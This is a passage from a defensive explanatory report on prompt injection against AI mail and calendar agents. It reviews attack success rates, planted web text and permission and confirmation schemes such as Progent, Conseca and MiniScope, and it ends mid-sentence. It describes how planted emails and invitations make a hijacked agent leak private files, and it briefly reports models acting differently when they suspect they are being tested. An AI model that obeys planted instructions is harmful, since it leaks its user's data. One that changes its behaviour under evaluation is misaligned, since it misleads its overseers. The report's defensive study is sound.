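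Automated tools that search for weaknesses in agents can also fail to deliver a proper attack, so a clean result may not mean that the agent resisted. Zhou and colleagues built GreyZone to evaluate these tools. It has 46 scenarios in ten real applications, including an email assistant connected to a Gmail emulator. Its first two case studies used one tool, Promptfoo, on a coding agent and a company collaboration platform. They provide no success rate for email agents, but they show why a company should check which attacks its testers delivered before it relies on a report of no findings.

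### Rates from the developers

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The 0.2% for Opus 5 comes from one of these. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes its comparison of how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
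|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic reported these results for its own and its competitors' models, so it had an interest in the outcome. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks that its designers consider broadly applicable. Because the attacks are fixed, the benchmark can compare models fairly, but it can't show how often an attacker who had studied Opus 5 would succeed. The equivalent figure in CAISI's 2025 tests is the 11% success rate, not the 81%.

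Anthropic has also published results against attackers who could adapt their methods. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in a coding environment, Gray Swan's adaptive tool hijacked Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Professional testers also attacked the model as a browser agent, in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser is 31% before safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that other developers' model cards don't break down their results by type of software in this way.

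Opus 5 did far better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios, a figure that again comes from Anthropic's own card. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the headline overstates it. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model that fails 2.3% of the time would pass all 129 about one time in 20. The result also may not carry over to an agent that works through a mail connector, which reads different text and has different tools.

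Attack success rates can vary widely with the type of software an agent uses. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models on AgentDojo, warns in its title against applying a score for one route of attack to another. A low success rate in coding tests therefore doesn't show that it is safe to connect an agent to a mailbox.

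Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Why a rate of 1% can still matter

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

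*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 0.01 and 100 emails, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and the published results show how far the formula can be from the truth:

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five planted goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
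| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also mentions rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

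In every row, repetition helps the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because a benchmark mixes cases where the agent is vulnerable with cases where the attack almost never works. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed 2% of the time and the other half never work. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 63% of attacks will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. In fact, 87% of the first half and none of the second would succeed, or 43% overall.

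The formula can also give too low an estimate. It assumes that the quality of the attacks stays the same, but a real attacker can drop failed attacks and improve the rest. The outsider in Maya's thread gets little feedback from her agent, though he may be able to practise on his own copy of the same product. But a hundred strange emails from one supplier would probably attract her attention, or her company's.

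Attackers who don't care whom they hit can send the same email to many people. If the agents of 10,000 people read it and the average success rate is 1%, the attackers can expect to hijack 100 agents. That figure is an average, and individual campaigns may fall far from it because people who use the same assistant share its weaknesses. One campaign may fail almost everywhere, and the next may hijack thousands of agents. For the same reason, a developer's fix would protect many users at once.

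### How simulated accounts can mislead

Tests can make agents look more vulnerable than they are in use. Benchmarks usually put the malicious text where the agent will find it, while a real email must get past spam filters and turn up in the agent's search. Some tests also run the model without the provider's classifiers, approval requests or restrictions on links. A test may count an attack as successful even if the agent only sent a harmless message. Testers may also know the agent's exact tools and tasks, which an outsider may not.

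Other features of these tests make agents look safer than they are. Developers can train models against a fixed set of old attacks, and simulated mailboxes are tidier than real ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful with a suspicious email because the mailbox looks artificial, attacks will succeed less often in the test than they would in real use.

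These errors don't cancel out predictably. A benchmark is better for comparing models or defences under the same attack than for estimating the chance that someone's mail will leak this year.

### Evidence from outside research

Text planted to hijack AI agents is easy to find online, but evidence that it has reached agents in real use is more limited. No report considered here confirms that criminals have used it to steal from someone's mailbox, calendar or cloud storage.

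In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The company searched for typical phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each match and checked the results by hand. Most matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away.

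A few pages tried to steal data, and others tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought that most of these came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. It found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. The search would also miss attacks with unusual wording, and Common Crawl excludes private email and most social media.

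Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's findings and a report from the security company Forcepoint in the same week. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also studied how common planted text is on web pages and what it is meant to do. In both titles, "in the wild" means that people outside the laboratory have written such text, not that an agent followed it or had access to anything worth stealing.

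The strongest evidence for attacks that get closer to agents concerns add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Niu and colleagues cite the discovery of more than 1,184 malicious add-ons, called Skills, on OpenClaw's official marketplace. A Skill can put instructions straight into the agent's context, but the user or the agent has to install it first, which makes it more like a malicious phone app than an email from a supplier. The number of malicious Skills also doesn't measure how many people installed one or lost data.

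Flaws in office assistants, such as EchoLeak, have no confirmed victims, although victims could easily have missed such a leak.

Google suggests that serious attacks have been lacking because they weren't worth the effort. They used to be difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. The company expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals automate their own work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents in this way. This doesn't mean they have used the tools to rob accounts, but good tools could raise the success rate considerably, as the trained email writer did in the memory test.

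## How far do narrower permissions limit the damage?

Even when the success rate is low, some attacks work, and the harm they do depends on what the agent can access. Willison and Meta have each proposed a rule about which abilities an agent should not have at the same time.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, draws on his explanation of EchoLeak to advise users that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of external communication that could be used to steal data.

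An ordinary mail connector breaks this rule if it can both read and send mail. Maya's mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and her agent can write to anyone. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data gets out, but nobody does this for tools that users combine themselves. Willison therefore advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because that rate counts as a failure in web security.

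Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three without a new session, which means a fresh context, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta uses an email assistant as its main example and removes each property in turn. For Maya, none of the three versions works without a cost:

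| Property removed | Meta's version | Effect on Maya's task |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | The supplier is a trusted sender, even if someone else is using his mailbox |
| B | The agent has no sensitive data or systems | It can't read her mail, so it can't arrange the meeting |
| C | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The supplier is the recipient, so only the check helps |

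An agent that reads outside email and can delete Maya's files, but can't send anything out, satisfies Willison's rule because it can't steal data. It still breaks Meta's rule because deletion changes state.

Meta's rule also has a gap. It lets an agent both process untrusted input and change state if the agent has no access to sensitive systems or data. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that this combination can still do harm. For example, a booking agent that sees only Maya's free/busy times could fill her week with false meetings. Meta could reply that her calendar is a sensitive system, but then the rule depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. Willison regrets that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

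An agent with full read-only access can still mislead its user. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answers, which the company considers one of the less serious outcomes. But if a purchasing manager asks for a supplier's account number, a false answer could cost more than a leaked email.

A fresh session also gives less protection when an agent has long-term memory, because a false memory can carry an attack from one session to the next. To follow Meta's rule strictly, a developer would have to treat any memory the agent wrote after reading outside content as untrustworthy input.

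### Counting the paths through Maya's account

Counting the paths open to an attacker illustrates how much narrower permissions can help. A path is one combination of an entry point, a data store and an outlet. Maya's fully connected agent has three entry points (an email, an invitation and a shared file) and three data stores (her mailbox, calendar and cloud storage). It has four outlets: sending mail, inviting a guest, sharing a file, and writing in an item that an outsider can see.

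*3 × 3 × 4 = 36 paths*

Now suppose the agent can read only the thread with the supplier, see when Maya is free or busy, and reply within that thread. It has one entry point, two stores of data (the thread and the free/busy times) and one outlet.

*1 × 2 × 1 = 2 paths*

The agent can no longer reach the competing bids, but it can still expose the email thread and Maya's free/busy times. The supplier has already seen most of the thread, though perhaps not an internal reply that the mail program grouped with it. Maya's free/busy times for one afternoon in October are harmless, but several months of them would show when she is likely to be on holiday, which would help someone impersonate her.

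The count leaves out harm that doesn't involve leaking data. The agent still writes in Maya's name, so it could accept a price she never agreed to. The count also leaves out links and images in the agent's answers, because they can leak data without any permission to send. Unless the program that displays the answers blocks them, they give the broad agent a fifth outlet and the narrow one a second, which raises the totals to 45 and 4 paths.

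The number of paths, which measures how far a hijacked agent can reach, falls from 36 to 2. That doesn't make Maya 18 times safer, because the paths differ in how easy they are to use and how much harm they can do. The narrower permissions also don't make this hijack less likely, because the planted message is in the one thread the agent has to read.

The narrow agent is also less useful, because it can agree on a time with the supplier but can't put the meeting in the calendar. Maya would have to do that herself or let the agent create an event with the supplier as its only guest, which would add an outlet.

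### What Google and Microsoft permissions can express

Maya can't create this narrow agent from a consent screen, because OAuth scopes cover an operator, such as a money transfer, but not its operands, such as the amount and the recipient (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *Beyond OAuth*, 2026). If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and approval lets the agent send any amount to anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions someone has authorised.

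For each way of narrowing access, the table shows what the two companies' permissions can do and what requires an added layer, a program that checks the agent's calls before they reach the service.

| Way of narrowing | Google | Microsoft | Left to an added layer or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write grants | Yes | Yes | Checking that a connector requests no more than it needs |
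| Selected files | Yes, with `drive.file` | Yes, with an administrator's consent | Choosing files afresh for each task |
| Restricted recipients | No mail scope for this | No mail scope for this | Checking the address in every call |
| A grant for one task | No | No | Linking calls to the task and ending access afterwards |
| Short token lifetimes | Yes, but refresh tokens renew access | Yes, but refresh tokens renew access | Preventing renewal after the task |
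| Revocation | Yes | Yes | Undoing what the agent has already done |
| Separate agents for separate services | Yes, through separate grants | Yes, through separate grants | Controlling the text that passes between agents |
| Limits on who can add calendar items | A calendar setting, not a scope | Not a Graph scope | Hiding invitations until the user accepts them |

Many agents lack the added layer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits that developers use to build agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, the toolkits control which tools an agent has but do not check whether each call, with its actual arguments, is authorised. Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a gate that uses fixed rules to block unauthorised calls before they run.

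Separate permissions for reading and writing limit the damage only if the connector requests the narrower one. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the minimum their tools required, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission for 50 operations but needed only 32, and its Google Calendar connector had permission for 12 but needed only 5. ChatGPT presented both connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed them to change and delete emails and events. The connectors may have changed since 2025.

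**Restricted recipients.** A layer that lets the agent write only to people in the current thread would prevent a stranger outside that thread from using an email to make the agent send him the bids. It wouldn't stop the attack on Maya, because the supplier is in the thread. It would greatly limit worms, though. If each hijacked agent can pass the text to only one other person, *n* is 1 and *n × p* can't exceed 1, so the number of newly hijacked agents can't grow. This holds only if the planted text doesn't survive into later tasks, where the agent writes to other people.

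Dividing Gemini into separate agents didn't stop the invitation attacks, but giving each agent its own permissions still limits what it can do by itself. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that if a credential isn't in the agent's context, nobody can misuse it there, however cleverly they manipulate the agent. The paper proposes an upper limit for each role, a classifier that identifies the task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions, which could automatically enforce a rule like Meta's.

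### The smallest grant is not always unique

Advice to grant the least access assumes that each task has a single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption using Google's and Microsoft's tables of the operations each permission allows. A set was minimal if no other set sufficient for the task allowed only some of the same operations. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, had at least two minimal sets, each allowing operations the other did not. For Google, the figure was 3.2%.

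An application can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with one minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. In other cases, one grant gives access to more data and the other allows more changes, so the better choice depends on whether the user is more worried about leaks or damage. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages describe the two catalogues, not how often someone like Maya would face such a choice.

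Agents do not reliably assess these differences. Xu offered six leading models minimal and larger grants and asked them to choose the one with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu also compared the grants' risk by the number of operations allowed, the number that make changes, the number of services reached, and whether administrative functions were included. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was no worse on any of these measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

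Requesting permissions one step at a time, as the Model Context Protocol recommends, did better. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of Google operations, taking the narrowest available grant at each step. In 98.8–99.5% of the sequences, the resulting permissions were as small as any grant that would cover the whole sequence. The simulation considered each task separately and did not address permissions left over from earlier tasks.

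### Short token lifetimes and revocation

Access tokens often expire after about an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a copied one. But a hijacked agent may need only three calls to search for the bids, open them and reply. A refresh token also lets the program renew its access, so a short lifetime helps only if renewal stops after the task.

If Maya refused the agent a refresh token, it would lose access soon after each task, so a planted message couldn't hijack it overnight. But the agent also couldn't sort her mail overnight, and she would have to sign in more often.

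Revoking a grant ends it before it expires. The program can then no longer obtain new access tokens, but a token it already has may work until that token expires if the service doesn't check each request with the authorisation server. An added layer can block access sooner by refusing the agent's next call.

Neither method undoes what the agent has already done. An email it sent stays sent, and a file it shared with an outsider stays shared, because that permission belongs to the file and not to the agent's token. The planted message is also still in the mailbox, so if Maya revokes the grant, finds nothing wrong and reconnects the agent, it could read the message and be hijacked again.

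### Token exchange and detailed authorisation requests

Two OAuth extensions can fit a grant more closely to a particular task. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), token exchange represents one party acting for another, and Rich Authorization Requests carry structured details of the requested actions.

Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. If Maya's assistant had an orchestrator and a separate calendar agent, the exchange could work as follows:

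1. The orchestrator's program sends the authorisation server a token that represents Maya and another that identifies the calendar agent.
2. It specifies the service the calendar agent needs to reach and the scope it needs, such as free/busy times.
3. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token for that service and scope.
4. The calendar agent presents the new token, which can identify both Maya and the agent acting for her.

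A hijacked calendar agent could then read only free/busy times, and anyone reading the logs could tell the agent's actions from Maya's. But the standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Whether it is narrower depends on the server's policy and on the program not letting a hijacked model decide what to request. Token exchange also can't create a scope that the service doesn't offer, so it can't by itself limit an agent to one email thread.

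RFC 9396, the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application send structured details alongside or instead of scope names. For Maya, the details could include the type of action (a reply), the thread and the permitted recipient. She could then decide on the consent screen whether the agent may reply to this supplier in this thread.

Sharma and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. Each call would still need its own authorisation, so the user would again have to be asked at every step. Some details are also unknown at the start. If a user wants to transfer a quarter of his balance, nobody can put the amount in the request until the agent has looked up the balance. The objection is weaker in Maya's case because she knows the thread and the recipient before the agent begins. Only the meeting time is missing, and a wrong time does little harm.

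The larger difficulty is that the mail service, or an added layer, must interpret and enforce these details. Even then, the authorisation would not restrict what the agent writes in its reply.

Sharma and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, PAuth, in which the user's task authorises only the calls needed to carry it out. Each service uses a language model to translate the task into the exact calls it should receive, and checks signed records of where the values in each call came from. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the service accepts a payment of $100 but rejects one of $101. In their tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls, which altered details, substituted other tools or skipped conditions.

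Those results depend on the task being unambiguous and the service's model translating it correctly. "Arrange a meeting with the supplier" does not specify the wording of an email, so it is much harder to translate into exact calls than a payment is. Google and Microsoft would also have to build such checks into their services, or let another company run them between the agent and the service.

### Who writes the policy for each task?

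An added layer needs a policy for each task, and Maya won't write one every time she wants a meeting. Researchers have tried several ways to generate these policies, with different risks that planted text will influence them:

| | Progent | Conseca | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the limits | A language model | A language model | A solver that uses the services' permission tables |
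| Whether it sees untrusted text | Not for the first policy, but it does for updates | Only context that the developer trusts | The solver reads no text, but planted text can influence the agent's plan |
| What the limits cover | Tools and their arguments | Tools and their arguments | Scopes |
| What happens if the task needs more | An approver accepts or refuses | The agent tries something else or asks the user | The user accepts or refuses |

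#### Progent

In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a model reads the user's task and writes rules for the calls it requires. Ordinary program code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. The model can revise the policy as the agent learns more, and a solver then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*:

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

*A(P)* is the set of calls that *P* allows. A change to *P* takes effect automatically if the new set lies entirely within the old one. Otherwise, the change is an expansion and requires approval.

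In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting messages, which need approval. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, the model restricts posting to that account, which doesn't need approval. Then the agent receives a planted email with instructions to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send mail, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

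With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The researchers simulated a careless user by having the approver accept every expansion of the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the initial policy was never updated, and 0% when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before, and that attacks designed to corrupt the updates raised the success rate only slightly.

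These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that Progent would have protected Maya's bids. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. If a company put file search in that category, the agent could open the bids, and a rule that allowed email to the supplier would let it send them there. Progent can restrict the text of an email, but the model would have to specify in advance what the text should not contain. The researchers say Progent doesn't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. They also left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests, both of which tried to make the agent favor another hotel.

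*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because it relies on correct policies, doesn't protect the agent's text answers, and may loosen its limits when tool results contain planted instructions. The solver addresses the last problem only if whoever approves expansions of the agent's permissions refuses the bad ones.

#### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy that limits the agent's actions. That model receives only the user's request and information that the developer trusts, so it doesn't receive the text of emails. In one example, a user asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send messages only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deletion.

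They tested a prototype on 20 office tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed policy that forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed policy that forbids all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20, almost the same loss as with a fixed policy that gave much less protection. Part of the loss occurred because the simple agent got stuck when a policy refused an unnecessary step, such as creating an empty file. The security test is weak evidence of security in general because it used an old model and only one attack, a planted email containing a request to forward messages about security flaws. With Conseca, the agent forwarded those messages only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent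 emails.

The prototype's list of trusted information includes file names. That may be reasonable on one person's computer, but it is questionable in shared cloud storage, where an outsider can choose a file's name. Nassi and colleagues listed the titles of shared documents among the possible entry points for attacks on Gemini.

Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two fundamental limits. First, a policy can be only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. Second, a model that can't see the content of emails can't predict what a user will need after asking the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Progent can handle that request by expanding its policy, but only if it exposes the model to the email.

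#### MiniScope

MiniScope uses a solver instead of a language model to write the policy. The agent submits a plan, and the solver finds the set of scopes that covers every call in it while allowing the fewest operations. MiniScope then prompts for any missing permissions, which the user can allow once, for the session or always. It stores the user's real credentials itself and attaches them only to calls that the current permissions cover.

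Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. To follow that instruction, a hijacked agent must add the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for full access to the mailbox, which gives the user a chance to notice that a reply shouldn't require it.

MiniScope's solver chose scopes better than language models did. The commercial models found the smallest grant for 70–83% of requests and the open models for 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. But Xu points out that the paper doesn't discuss whether several grants can tie for smallest. On some Microsoft tasks, the solver would therefore choose between a grant that risks leaks and one that risks damage, without telling the user.

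Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the grants, the delay and the number of confirmations, but not how many attacks got through. MiniScope also isn't designed to stop misuse within a scope. If Maya lets the agent send mail for the session, it can write to anyone during that time.

### Can access be broad over time but narrow in each task?

The main objection to all these limits is that a general assistant is useful because its access is broad. A user who connects her accounts in June doesn't know what she will ask for in October. If narrow permissions keep the agent from finding an old contract when she needs it, she may search for it herself.

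But the user can give the agent access to one part at a time, even if it eventually reaches everything. Sharma and colleagues compare this to an escrow company, which handles the payments when someone buys a house. It can make every payment in the signed contract, but it can't take more money from the buyer the following month. MiniScope applies the same idea to scopes. It starts with no permissions and discards those the user granted for a session when the session ends.

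The tests give this reply some support. An agent restricted by Conseca completed 12 tasks, compared with 14 for an unrestricted agent, and few of Progent's updates required approval. But researchers chose those tasks, and most had a clear goal. Narrow access works less well when the user asks the agent to deal with everything in the inbox, or to find anything relevant to a negotiation. It is also hard to combine with background work, because nobody is there to approve wider access. Meta admits that such uses don't fit its rule neatly.

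Users can also undo the narrowing themselves. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, having permanently granted all the permissions. The agent then had as much access as one given every permission on the first day.

Splitting the work between sessions can keep the agent's access narrow even when Maya's needs are broad. In one session, the agent could read the bids and prepare notes for her, without being able to send anything out. In a new session without those notes, it could arrange the meeting from the supplier's thread and her free/busy times, since it doesn't need the bids to find a free slot on Thursday.

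Keeping the bids and the reply in separate sessions fails if Maya wants the agent to tell the supplier that a rival has offered better terms, without revealing the price. The agent then has to read the bids and write the reply in the same session. A permission can allow or forbid the reply, but it can't allow the hint while blocking the price. Unless another check can do that reliably, Maya has to read the message before the agent sends it.

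## Do confirmation steps stop a hijacked agent?

A confirmation step requires the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out, as Maya does when she reads the agent's reply before it goes to the supplier. Meta's rule relies on human approval when a task needs all three risky properties, and Google added approval requests to Gemini after the invitation attacks. How much protection confirmation steps give depends on what the agent asks, when it asks, and whether the user reads the question.

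### Three questions an agent can ask

| Question | In Maya's case | How often she answers | What she can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent connect to this service? | Connect her mail | Once, until she disconnects it | Whether she trusts the product with her mail |
| May it use this tool? | Send mail | Once, once per session or at each use | Whether the task needs the tool |
| May it perform this exact action? | Send this reply to this supplier | Every time | Whether the recipient and contents are right |

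Only asking Maya to confirm the exact action can stop the attack on her, because the bid figures appear only in the text of the reply. She connected her mail in good faith, and the agent needs the sending tool to arrange a meeting by email.

According to Anthropic, a user connects a service to Claude once, then separately chooses which connected services Claude may use in a conversation. In an organisation, an account owner can also set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, the owner can let Claude search and summarise mail but block it from sending any, and individual users cannot override this. "Needs approval" relies on the judgement of the person who answers the request, while "Blocked" limits the agent without anyone having to review what it does.

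A single approval can cover many later actions. When a task in a shared channel first requires someone's connectors, Anthropic's Claude privately asks that person for permission. If they choose "Allow", Claude uses the connectors as needed for the task and asks again only before posting something that looks sensitive.

UT Austin tells its ChatGPT users that the setting for when the agent asks for approval doesn't change what the agent can access. Suppose Maya makes her agent ask before every email. Its token still permits sending, so only the program that asks her prevents it from sending without approval. If she tires of being asked and chooses "Always allow", the agent can then send email without asking, and no new consent screen appears.

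### What the products ask by default

Claude's defaults for office accounts have recently become looser. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions for its Gmail, Calendar and Drive connectors stated that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, and before it shares, moves or bins a file. The current version, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, limits that default to sessions outside "auto mode". In auto mode, software, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Claude can then send an email without asking unless the automated check flags it or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

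Auto mode began in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week. If Maya's company has a Team plan, she will have to change a setting to keep approving each email herself. She can choose "Manual" mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

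The mode also changes what an administrator's tool settings mean. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a page from a course on Claude, combines them as follows:

| Mode | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Claude asks the user | Refused |
| Auto | Reading runs; the automated check decides on writing and deleting | The automated check decides | Refused |
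| Skip | Runs | Runs | Refused |

By this account, Manual mode is the only mode in which "Needs approval" guarantees that a person is asked. But according to Anthropic's own instructions, an organisation's approval requirement still applies in auto mode. An administrator who relies on "Needs approval" should test it. "Blocked" has the same effect in every mode.

Some limits on Claude's browser extension apply in every mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude always needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website, and that it may never permanently delete emails or files. The guide also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content". Taken literally, this would stop Maya's agent from moving the meeting to Thursday at the supplier's request. A looser reading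 brings back the problem of deciding which instructions serve the user's task.

Other makers' defaults differ. Mistral AI's agent, Work, asks before it sends an email, creates an event or modifies a file. The user can answer "Continue", "Always allow" or "Decline", and can also approve particular functions in advance. Gemini asks before operations that Google considers risky, but this did not stop the calendar attack that Miggo reported. Which actions the maker counts as risky therefore matters as much as whether the agent asks at all. An invitation to a guest can carry as much information as an email, so an agent that asks before sending emails but not invitations can still leak data through invitations.

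### Which steps of an attack a confirmation can catch

Suppose that Maya's agent asks before it changes or sends anything, but not before it reads:

| Step of the attack | Does the agent ask? | What Maya could notice |
|---|---|---|
| It opens the supplier's email | No | Nothing, because she asked for this |
| It searches her files for the competing bids | No | A search unrelated to the meeting, if the program displays its steps |
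| It opens the bids | No | The name of the file, if displayed |
| It sends the reply with the figures | Yes | The figures, if the request includes the full text |

Agents usually don't ask for confirmation before reading something, because they read so much. An agent may open a dozen emails to arrange one meeting, and a user who had to approve each one would save little effort by using the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't check file reads and searches either, because they are on a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything.

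If the agent needs approval only for writes, it can still collect data without asking, so the confirmation step has to stop the data from leaving. By the time Maya sees a request, the bids are already in the agent's context. If she refuses the reply, they stay there, and the hijacked agent may next try to send them through an invitation or a shared file. The outsider gets the bids if she approves any one of these requests during the session.

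Some outlets have no step at which the user could be asked to confirm. In EchoLeak, the data left through a web address in Copilot's answer, and nobody approves an answer before reading it. If the agent gives Maya a false account number, nothing passes through an outlet, so there is no request to confirm. Saving that number in the agent's memory might trigger a request, but the number would look like any other fact from a supplier's email. When the agent works while Maya is asleep, a request either waits until she wakes up or goes unanswered.

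### How often people notice a bad request

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode is a study of how people answer permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

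The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:
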